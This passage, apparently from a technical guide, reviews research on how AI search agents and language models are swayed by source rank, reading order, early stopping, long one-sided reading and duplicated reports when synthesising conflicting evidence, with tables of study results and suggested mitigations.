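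Other shopping experiments found stronger effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports large position effects that differ between models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. In *CAVEAT* (2026), which used shops designed to steer the buyer, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks. Each time, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages while a better one was further down.

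These results are consistent with each other if rank matters most when an agent has little other information. Rank may therefore matter more in a literature review than in an ordinary shop, because a list of papers shows titles and snippets, which reveal much less about quality than the easily compared prices and ratings in a product listing. Showing the agent each study's design and sample size in the results list could reduce its reliance on rank.

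### Changes of opinion during long reading

The first sources an agent opens may also affect how it judges later ones. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political survey questions, such as whether to support gun control, before and after a task. In the reading task, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and nobody in the conversation tried to persuade them. In the research task, an agent searched for material on the same topics and took notes.

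| Model | Stated positions changed after long reading | Stated positions changed after research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

After long reading, the models generally moved towards the politics of the text. The shift grew as they read more conservative text, but with progressive text it usually came early or not at all. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect because the agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents.

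They also removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question. This did not consistently shrink the shifts, which suggests that a text's general viewpoint, as well as its specific arguments, can influence a model. But the remaining text can still contain plenty of relevant argument.

Some of these changes may be random, though GPT-5's 1.7% after research suggests that random variation is small for that model. The questions were about political values, and some of the texts argue strongly for a position, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trial reports. The experiment also did not have models read both sides in different orders. For a literature review, it mainly suggests the precaution of not giving an agent a book-length argument for one side before it has seen anything from the other. Short notes on each source would also reduce the one-sided text in its context.

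### Search budgets and opening quotas

A review needs enough searches and page openings to check more than one answer. Three actions, as in the Stellenbrook test, are too few because a reviewer who runs one search and opens one document from each side has none left to resolve a disagreement.

An agent with a larger budget can divide it between several directions before committing to one. Zhou and colleagues' HypoSearch system writes up to five possible directions and gives each to a separate agent with a limited budget. Each agent collects evidence for and against its direction and can change course. Another agent then compares their evidence.

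With Qwen3.5-122B, HypoSearch raised accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary agents and keeping the most confident answer achieved 58.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from making several attempts. HypoSearch's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tool calls. With another model, Kimi K2.5, it used about 133 per question, while five ordinary runs used about 205. Both approaches use many more tool calls than a single run.

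For the standing-desk question, separate agents could investigate whether the desks reduce pain, make no difference, or help only people who already have pain. They should return their sources as well as their conclusions, so the final comparison covers all the evidence.

An opening quota requires the agent to read a minimum number of sources on each side. Software should enforce it, because an instruction may have little effect. The instruction to read both sides increased how often Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence by only 4 points. A good quota has three further features:

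- It counts studies, not pages. Otherwise the small standing-desk trial, its press release and the news story could fill the quota for one side.
- It includes at least one search worded for the other side, since the first list may contain no contrary study to open.
- It applies only to reading. If ten good trials find a benefit and two do not, opening two from each side is a sensible start, but the conclusion should still reflect all twelve.

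### Stopping rules

Agents that decide for themselves when to stop searching often stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *CAVEAT*, agents frequently stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so this statement does not reliably indicate that a search is complete.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how a single, directly stated false answer affects agents that would otherwise work out the answer from records. In one task, the agent had to combine several records to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The experimenters then added one short trade article that named the wrong supplier, and left every record in place. Across the 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek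 V4 Flash. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and read fewer of the records.

*DRNOISE* also gives a simple model of stopping early. Suppose an agent has seen a false answer and needs m more steps to refute it. At each step there is a probability s that it stops and gives the false answer. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, then:

probability of a false answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

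The agent gives the false answer 49% of the time if it has a 20% chance of stopping at each of three steps. Requiring a minimum number of searches helps, but raising the maximum does not, because the agent stops on its own before reaching it.

Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, provide an unusually detailed example of stopping rules. Their agent searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. Ordinary software enforces these rules:

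1. The agent can see at most 80 papers, read 20 in full and work for 16 rounds.
2. If it has recorded no magnetic order, it stops after three searches in a row find no new paper on the material.
3. Once it has recorded an order, it stops after three rounds in a row add no new one.
4. If its answer contains two disputed orders that cannot both be right under the same conditions, it gets one more search and one more round of reading.

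In 78 of 108 runs, the agent decided on its own to answer. The third rule ended 16 runs and the second ended 14, while none reached the 16-round limit. Five runs included the extra round for conflicts. So the rules mostly prevented endless searching, and only the extra round made the agent continue after it was ready to answer. Sun and Peng warn that the second rule can end a search before a decisive paper appears, especially if the paper's title does not include the material.

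A rule based on new findings also fails when an agent keeps searching in the terms of its first answer, because the agent will find nothing new and wrongly conclude that its search is complete. For the standing-desk review, a better rule would be to stop only after three searches in a row find no new eligible trial, with each search using different vocabulary and at least one looking for trials that found no benefit. If the trials conflict, the agent should search once more for an explanation.

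Asking a model whether the evidence is sufficient is more flexible. *IntrAgent* (Ma, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find details within a single paper. After each section, a model judges whether the details collected so far answer the question. Users can choose a "conservative" setting to read fewer sections or an "aggressive" one to read more. Across a whole literature, the model's judgment would not account for studies that the search had missed, so it should supplement a fixed minimum rather than replace it.

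An external check can also keep an agent from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that an agent tended to settle on the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass, even with a reworded prompt. A separate program then blocked the agent from stopping when its best candidate was too close to the baseline to be a clear improvement. In one run, the agent searched further and still kept the baseline.

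### Signs of early commitment in the log

The log of queries and opened pages can show an early commitment that the finished report hides. Zhou and colleagues use two measures:

- concrete share = queries about a specific candidate ÷ all queries
- switch rate = changes of direction ÷ all queries

An agent that makes one broad query about standing desks and then nine about the small trial and its authors has a concrete share of 0.9 and a switch rate of 0.1. On BrowseComp, agents with a high concrete share and a low switch rate succeeded 25% of the time. Those that switched often but rarely investigated anything specific succeeded 26% of the time. Agents that scored high on both measures did best. A language model assigned the labels, and harder questions may have caused some of the bad patterns, so these measures are better for choosing which logs to read than for judging a review.

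The log also shows where the agent lost the contrary evidence, and each case needs a different response.

| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first query, every query contains the same answer | The agent is not finding contrary evidence | Search again in neutral or opposite terms |
| A contrary study appears in the results, but the agent never opens it | It is not opening contrary evidence | Enforce an opening quota |
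| The agent opens a contrary study, but the report never mentions it | It is not using what it read | Ask a new conversation to compare the studies |
| The agent opens pages that its own notes call irrelevant | It is continuing with a bad query | Use a separate filter on the results |
| The agent reports "no evidence" after one or two queries | It stopped too early | Require a minimum number of differently worded searches |

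## Reading conflicting sources side by side

Once an agent has opened its sources, or a person has supplied them, the model has several documents in its context window. Experiments have found that their order affects the answer to different degrees. Reversing two documents changed a quarter of the answers from some small models, but order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol, a recent large model, across hundreds of invented disputes. Some models favour the first document and others favour the last.

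### How position can affect an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through many layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, and a set of attention weights that add up to 1 determines how much comes from each. Four features of this process can make position matter.

The first is causal masking, which lets a token use only itself and the tokens before it. If the small standing-desk trial comes first, the model processes it without information from the larger trial, then processes the larger trial in light of the small one. Swapping their order reverses this.

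A rough calculation shows how causal masking can favour early text. Suppose one layer mixes each of three sources evenly with everything before it. The first source stays as it was, the second becomes half first source and half second, and the third becomes an equal mix of all three. If the answer then draws evenly on these three mixtures, it gets 61% of its information from the first source, 28% from the second and 11% from the third. Real models don't weight text evenly, and each layer also carries a token's own information forward, so the imbalance can be much smaller.

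The second feature is the attention sink. Many models put most of their attention on the first few tokens, even when those tokens carry little meaning. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful, and the first token is the only one available at every position. The first tokens in a prompt usually belong to the instructions, so a sink doesn't automatically favour the first source.

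The third, positional encoding, gives the model each token's position. A widely used version rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. This can favour text close to the question, and the question often comes after the sources.

Finally, a model learns during training where useful information tends to be. It learns to rely on the most recent words if they are usually the best guide to the next one, but it also has to learn to use details from much earlier if the next word sometimes depends on them.

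### Training models to recall lists

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested the effect of training demands by training three small models from scratch (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B) on lists of 64 random nouns.

| Training task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the whole list in any order | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting from the beginning of the list |
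| Repeat only the last few items, between one and seven | Better recall of items nearer the end |
| Do both | The two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end best and the middle worst |

Llama still recalled nearly everything after training on both tasks, but it began its answers from both ends of the list.

The preference for recent items follows directly from the second task. The preference for the beginning is harder to explain, because the first task needs every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on the first task. A recurrent network, which processes words strictly in sequence, also favoured the beginning. T5, which lets each word in the list draw on words both before and after it, was about equally likely to start anywhere. This supports causal masking as a cause, although the two networks differ in other ways.

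The next test disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. Recall of whole lists worsened, most of all for the first item, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their advantage on early items. Recall of the last few items barely changed. So the preferences for early and late items seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms, and a fix for one may not affect the other.

Salvatore and colleagues found similar patterns when models filled in missing parts of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training. They did not test positional encoding, but they cite earlier work in which rescaling it reduced the weakness in the middle.

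These noun-recall experiments show how position can affect a model's access to information. Weighing conflicting evidence also requires the model to decide which of two trials to believe, and the experiments didn't test that.

### The U-shaped curve and later results

In 2023, a team led by Nelson Liu reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. The finding became known as "lost in the middle". Some later tests did not reproduce it.

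Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation based on how full the context window is. The original inputs had up to about 6,000 tokens, while one test that found no U-shape used about 100,000. Veseli and colleagues put a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length. The six open-weight models they tested had context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

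The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to or below the accuracy for those in the middle, while passages at the end kept their advantage. A 90,000-token set of papers would fill 70% of a 128,000-token window but 9% of a million-token window, so the same papers could produce different position effects in two models.

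Most of this position effect came from models failing to find the passage. Veseli and colleagues paired each question that needed reasoning with a simpler one about a fact stated in the text. When a model got the stated fact right, the passage's position had little influence on its reasoning.

*Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with passages from a real search system. Models answered questions about images using ten passages, and only the position of the passage with the answer changed. Accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when that passage came first than when it came last, in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. For one model, accuracy was 45% with the passage first, 32% in the middle and 29% at the end. Removing the image did not shrink the gap, so the effect came from how the models handled text.

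The search system had ranked the other nine passages highly, but they lacked the right answer, and models often took a wrong answer from one of them. Adding a second passage with the right answer helped little if the first position already held one. In a literature review, a confirming study late in the list could therefore have less influence than it should.

However, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) found no preference for passages at the beginning when three models were given ten passages in shuffled order. Randl and colleagues measured influence by removing passages in different combinations and checking how the probability of the answer changed. The passages averaged only 50 to 90 words, and the researchers suggest that the prompts were short enough for the models to take in completely.

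### The same two health documents in both orders

These tests mostly measure whether a model can find the relevant passage. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested what happens when two relevant documents contradict each other. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that opposed it. Six open-weight models answered with no documents, with one, and with both in each order.

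| Documents supplied | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct document only | 91.6% | 5.7 |
| Incorrect document only | 42.5% | 45.6 |
| Both, correct document first | 82.5% | 8.4 |
| Both, incorrect document first | 71.4% | 16.8 |

The models did about as well with the correct document first as with no documents, but 11 points worse with the incorrect one first.

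The flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changed when the documents swapped places, ranged from 11.4% to 25.2%.

| Model | Accuracy, correct document first | Accuracy, correct document second | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Meditron3 8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
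| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

Han and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of letting the model pick words at random, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the flips.

The flip rate reveals order effects that average accuracy hides. Every flip on a yes-or-no question turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the two kinds can be separated:

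answers that became wrong = (flip rate + drop in accuracy) ÷ 2

On average, moving the incorrect document to the front changed about 15% of answers from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. For Qwen3.5 9B, the figures were about 7% and 5%. Its accuracy fell by two points, which could be due to chance, but its answer depended on document order for one question in nine.

One question was "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", and the correct answer was "yes". The correct page recommended exercise and said it raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides. The other page said exercise is good for the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3 8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, with almost 100% probability both times.

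A careful reader could reconcile these pages, because they disagree mainly about what counts as lowering cholesterol. The models had to answer in one word, so they couldn't explain the difference, and Han and colleagues had switched off written reasoning in the two models that use it by default. A literature review normally has room to explain, so it may show fewer complete reversals.

### Confidence and abstention

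Confidence here is the probability a model gives to its chosen answer. Calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. If a model has 90% confidence in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, its calibration error for that group is 20 percentage points.

Putting the incorrect document first lowered the models' accuracy by 11 points but their average confidence by only about one point. A single confident answer is therefore weak evidence that a model would reach the same conclusion if the documents were in a different order.

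Han and colleagues tried to identify the questions a model should decline to answer. They trained a separate classifier to estimate the risk that an answer was both confident and wrong, using the model's confidence and numerical representations of the question and documents. Their score combines the two:

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × risk

An answer with 98% confidence and a 70% risk scores 0.14, while one with 80% confidence and a 10% risk scores 0.35, so the model would answer the second question before the first. Han and colleagues set thresholds intended to let the models answer 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions, then compared the accuracy of those answers with the accuracy from ranking by confidence alone.

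| Share of questions the model was meant to answer | Gain, incorrect document only | Gain, incorrect document first of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

When a model was given only an incorrect document, its confidence alone was no use for deciding which answers to withhold. Withholding the least confident answers left the rest slightly less accurate, on average, than the full set.

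The combined score is promising, but a reviewer could not use it directly. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of documents, using questions with known answers. A reviewer with an open question doesn't know which document is wrong or whether it came first. An alternative classifier, trained on drops in confidence instead of known errors, was worse at spotting errors than confidence alone.

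### Similarity to the first of three news articles

A review usually ends in several paragraphs of text, which makes a flip rate harder to define. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, compared summaries with their sources instead. The sources were 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders.

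Ma scored each overview against each article with three measures. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, ROUGE-L measures shared sequences of words, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the statements in the overview. For all three viewpoints, BERTScore was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first than when it came second or third. The second and third positions did not differ detectably. ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect of position.

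Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore, which is good evidence of a small primacy effect on the overviews' content or wording. A changed conclusion would be stronger evidence, because an overview can begin with the first article's topic, borrow more of its vocabulary and still represent all three sides fairly. The task also required neutrality, so the overviews had no overall verdict that could change.

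To test whether source order matters for a literature review, an experimenter could ask the model for a direction of effect and a certainty rating after each summary. Order has changed the conclusion if "probably reduces pain" becomes "no clear effect", whereas a change in wording alone is mostly a matter of style.

### When an event happened and where its report appears

People often arrange sources chronologically, so a model that favours the last source could be responding to its date or to its place in the text. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated the two with 500 invented scenarios. In each, two sources gave conflicting reports about something such as the location of an item. The experiment independently varied which event happened later and which report came first in the text.

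For two possible answers, A and B, the effects were:

- event-time effect = share choosing B when its event was at 12:00 − share choosing B when its event was at 08:00
- text-order effect = share choosing B when its report came first − share choosing B when its report came second

A positive text-order effect is a primacy effect, and a negative one is a recency effect. These are results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

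| Model | Event-time effect | Text-order effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |

Favouring the later event can be reasonable, because the situation may have changed since the earlier one. But the text here gives the times, so a report's place in the text is not a good reason to favour it. GPT-6 Sol followed the times almost perfectly and ignored text order. Qwen3.5 27B responded strongly to both, so a test that always listed events chronologically would have made it look better at using the times than it was.

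Zhang and colleagues also added a trusted record that settled the dispute. With it, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 9B answered correctly every time, although they showed large and opposite order effects without it. Position seems to matter most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for questions that call for a literature review.

In further tests, three Qwen models received extra text after the scenario. Restating the relevant facts cut the text-order effect from 42 to 7 points in Qwen3.5 27B and from 27 to 3 in Qwen3.6 27B. But irrelevant text of similar length cut it to 16 and 12 points on its own, possibly because any added text separates the last report from the question, which would weaken a preference for whatever comes just before the question. In Qwen3.5 9B, which favours the first report, the restatement increased the effect by about 10 points.

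### Why the results disagree

Differences between models explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios, and the effect of text order ranged from 39 points in favour of the first report to 44 points in favour of the second. Differences in documents, length or answer format cannot explain that range.

The gap also depends on the materials. Qwen3.5 9B had a gap of only 2 points with the health documents but 21 points with the invented scenarios, although it ran without written reasoning both times. It answered 87% of the health questions correctly without documents, but it could have had no prior information about the invented events. Background knowledge may therefore limit order effects in some cases. However, Phi-4 answered 82% of the health questions correctly without documents and still had the largest gap.

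Model size alone doesn't explain order effects well. Liu and colleagues found a 14.5-point gap between first and last position in a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 16.5 points at 7 billion and 10.5 at 32 billion. In the health test, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had the biggest gap. Newer training may reduce order effects more than larger size does. The three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models in the table above have order effects of 44, 28 and 8 points, from oldest to newest. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which a Qwen 2.5 model showed a stronger position bias than Llama 3 models in text retrieval.

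Written reasoning probably reduces the effect. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a passage of text and a short structured fact that contradicted each other, in both orders. This table shows how many more questions each model got exactly right when the correct evidence came first. A negative number means the model did better when the correct evidence came second.

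| Model | False structured fact | False text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.7 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

DeepSeek V3.2 is the most useful comparison because it was tested with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its order effects were about a third smaller. GPT-5.1's near-zero result in the table does not prove that order had no effect on it. On a second accuracy measure, which gives partial credit, GPT-5.1 scored 4.8 points higher when the structured fact was false and the correct evidence came second rather than first.

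The presence of false evidence reduced accuracy far more than its position did. Replacing the correct structured fact with a false one lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 87% to 32%. For that model, removing an unreliable source would have helped much more than moving it.

Forcing a one-word answer can exaggerate order effects, because a small change in a nearly balanced judgement becomes a complete reversal. But near-ties can't explain cases like the cholesterol question, where the model was almost certain in both orders. A forced choice also doesn't always produce an order effect, since GPT-6 Sol had to choose between two states too and showed none.

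Passage length could plausibly explain why Randl et al. and Liu et al. found different results, but neither study varied length alone. The studies also measured different things, and a passage can influence an answer without making it correct.

An effect of source type can also be mistaken for an effect of position. In a chat, the user's opinion is often next to the question, while retrieved documents are further away. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) presented a user's claim and a document's claim in both orders and averaged the results. The document's claim had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. If the document had always come first, that preference would have looked like a primacy effect.

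GPT-6 Sol's text-order effect was close to zero, and the supplied-evidence tests by Xiao and Yu and by Igoe and colleagues detected little or no effect in several other recent models. But all three tests used short or simple materials that stated the relevant facts clearly, so they don't establish that the same models would weigh a dozen long, ambiguous trial reports the same way in every order. In the scenario test, the commercial models ran with their providers' default settings while the Qwen models ran without written reasoning, so reasoning may account for part of the difference between the two groups.

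### How many sources to load together

A model needs the conflicting studies together to compare them, but irrelevant pages make position matter more. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of passages from 1 to 20, accuracy fell slowly if the passage with the answer came first and steeply if it came in the middle or at the end. For the standing-desk question, the two trial reports belong in the comparison. The sales page can stay out, and so can the press release and the news story unless they add details missing from the trial report.

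With dozens of studies, the reviewer can have the model summarise each one in a separate conversation and then give it the summaries to compare. Each summary should use the same fields, including study design, sample size, result and uncertainty. Summarising the studies separately keeps the final input short and stops one study from affecting how the model summarises another. But a detail left out of a summary cannot influence the conclusion, so the full reports should remain available for checking. If the studies report comparable numbers, ordinary software can combine them in a meta-analysis, whose result does not depend on the order of the studies.

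Keeping the input below half the context window is a reasonable precaution against losing the earliest sources. The order of the sources still matters, though, because Veseli and colleagues found the U-shaped position effect strongest in that range.

### Whether to sort by relevance or date

Sorting by relevance puts the search engine's top-ranked source first, where many models give it extra weight. This can help when one good passage answers a factual question, but it is riskier in a review that involves weighing conflicting studies.

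Some systems put the highest-ranked documents at both ends and the weakest in the middle. This assumes that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant information is at the start or end. Liu and colleagues found that the last position was no better than the middle in five of their six combinations, and reordering passages by rank did not improve accuracy compared with the usual arrangement.

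Sorting studies by date helps a person follow how the evidence developed, but it always puts newer studies nearer the end. A model with a recency effect would overrate them, and the reviewer could mistake this bias for a sensible preference for current evidence. It is safer to shuffle the list and print each study's publication date and data collection period beside it.

### What to tell the model about the order

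If the order is random, the prompt should state this, for example: "These studies are in random order, so position in the list is not evidence of quality. Each entry gives the study's date and design." Each entry can also include the study's search rank, if it has one.

Such a statement prevents a misunderstanding, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to remove an order effect. Zhao and colleagues warned every model that the evidence might conflict, but order still affected several of them. Zhang and colleagues took an organised record of the facts and added a rule for weighing evidence. The rule worked as intended in the two larger Qwen models, increasing the influence of a source's past accuracy by 39 and 47 points, but it changed the text-order effect by less than one point.

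Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they had models list every plausible answer with a short explanation before choosing one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10 points when the structured fact was false. When the text was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 points and Qwen3 8B's fell by 31. These figures average over both orders, so they don't show whether the method reduced order effects. The prompt should at least allow "the studies conflict" as an answer, so that the model doesn't have to choose a side when the studies really disagree.

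## Counting repeated reports of the same evidence

A model unaffected by reading order can still reach the wrong conclusion if it counts one study several times. A single trial can lead to a main paper, a follow-up paper, a safety analysis, a press release and dozens of news stories, all about the same participants. If those participants happened to do unusually well, every report will describe an unusually good result, whereas ten separate trials are unlikely to all get unusually good results by chance.

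Counting the same evidence twice can reverse a conclusion. The five invented studies in the Bayesian example give odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%, when each is counted once. If the search also returns a press release about the most favourable study, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the reader counts it as a sixth study, the odds rise to 2 and the probability to 67%. If the reader counts ten reports of that study separately, the odds exceed 130,000. Reading order does not affect these figures, so shuffling the sources would not reveal the mistake.

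### When repetition adds information

Independent replication adds the most evidence, because a new trial has new participants. An independent statistician who reanalyses the original trial's data may find a calculation error, and if they find none, the result deserves more confidence. But the reanalysis cannot show whether the participants were typical. A reporter who rewords the press release adds no evidence, because they have neither repeated the trial nor checked it.

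Some repeats fall in between. If two people separately read measurements off the same blurred scan, their agreement makes a misreading less likely, but it does nothing about faults in the scan. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a 1985 formula for the value of k such reports. It assumes normally distributed errors that are equally variable, with the same correlation ρ between any two:

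equivalent number of independent reports = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent reports, and adding more cannot raise this above 2. If the correlation is 1, any number of reports provides only as much information as one. Observational studies can also overlap because they share participants. *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies* (2026) examines this kind of overlap.

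The text of several reports may not reveal whether they rest on separate evidence or the same evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a company will default, one from its accounts, one from bank payments and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction, but all rely on one credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method using only the reports' content can always tell such groups apart.

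Bara also had a language model produce repeated reports from one source, then combined them as if they were independent. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the share of the resulting uncertainty ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%.

### Rewordings against distinct documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. It includes 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. Two language models labelled which answer each document supported, and a manual check of 100 documents confirmed 99% of their labels.

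Naphade gave four models only documents that opposed their initial answers to 200 of the questions, and recorded how many documents it took to change each answer. The documents were all different in one condition and all rewordings of a single document in the other.

| Model | Answers flipped, distinct documents | Answers flipped, rewordings | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, rewordings |
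| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes that repetition persuades models more than diverse evidence does. The flip rates support this in all four models, but the last two columns suggest the opposite, because models needed fewer distinct documents than repeated ones to change their answers. The averages in those columns include only questions where the model changed its answer, so they cover a somewhat different set of questions in each condition.

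The limited number of documents may explain part of the difference in flip rates. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, while an experimenter can generate as many rewordings as needed. Llama's results fit this explanation, because distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, and rewordings caught up as the number grew. Naphade also gives no margins of error for the flip rates.

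The experiment does show that the models double counted. Some answers changed only after the second or a later rewording, although rewordings after the first would have given a model that counted sources correctly almost no new evidence. But the comparison does not establish that one more rewording sways the models more than one more independent document.

Repetition had less effect when the models started with one document on each side. They then needed more evidence to change their answers, and distinct documents influenced Llama more than rewordings did, though some smaller models still responded more to rewordings. These results are a reason to search for the opposing side before adding more support for the first side.

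Naphade also found a primacy effect with balanced evidence. All the models were less likely to abandon their initial answer when the document that supported it came first. For Llama, the difference was 3.5%.

Asking a model which document mattered most is a poor way to find the cause of its answer. Naphade removed each document in turn to see which removal changed Llama's probabilities the most, and Llama named that document on only 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time. The 26% may slightly understate how well Llama identifies influential documents, because when two documents make the same argument, removing either one changes little. A better way to check whether a conclusion depends on one source is to remove that source and its copies, then run the question again.

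### Copied news reports and warning notes

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles. This is a lower bound, since many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Most of the copies examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

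They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had almost no evidence except the reports. A model that counted sources correctly would accept a claim backed by three identical copies of a report about as often as a claim backed by one report.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies with a one-source note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
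| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies greatly increased acceptance in the two smaller models. The increases in the Gemini models could be due to chance, and Flash's acceptance rate was already high. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims more often when the copies were reworded than when they were exact, so an exact-duplicate filter would miss the repeats that influenced it most. The apparent number of outlets also mattered, as Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

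The note in the last column stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. It had no significant effect on the smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the note as a warning against the story, when it should have counted the three reports as one. It rejected every claim, even though it had accepted 64% when given one unlabelled report. It also rejected true claims about invented people.

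Metales and colleagues also simulated a stream of news in which a false claim appeared once and ten other outlets copied it. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true ones, many of which had just one or two reports. An agent that stops searching once a few sources agree has the same weakness.

It worked better to remove copies before a model judged the claims. When the four models were given only one report from each detected group of copies, their acceptance of the copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and their acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. The text-matching detector did nothing against reworded copies. In a later test, Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and added a detector that compares names and numbers. Phi-4's acceptance of false claims fell from 57–67% to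 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones.

### Repetition and credible sources

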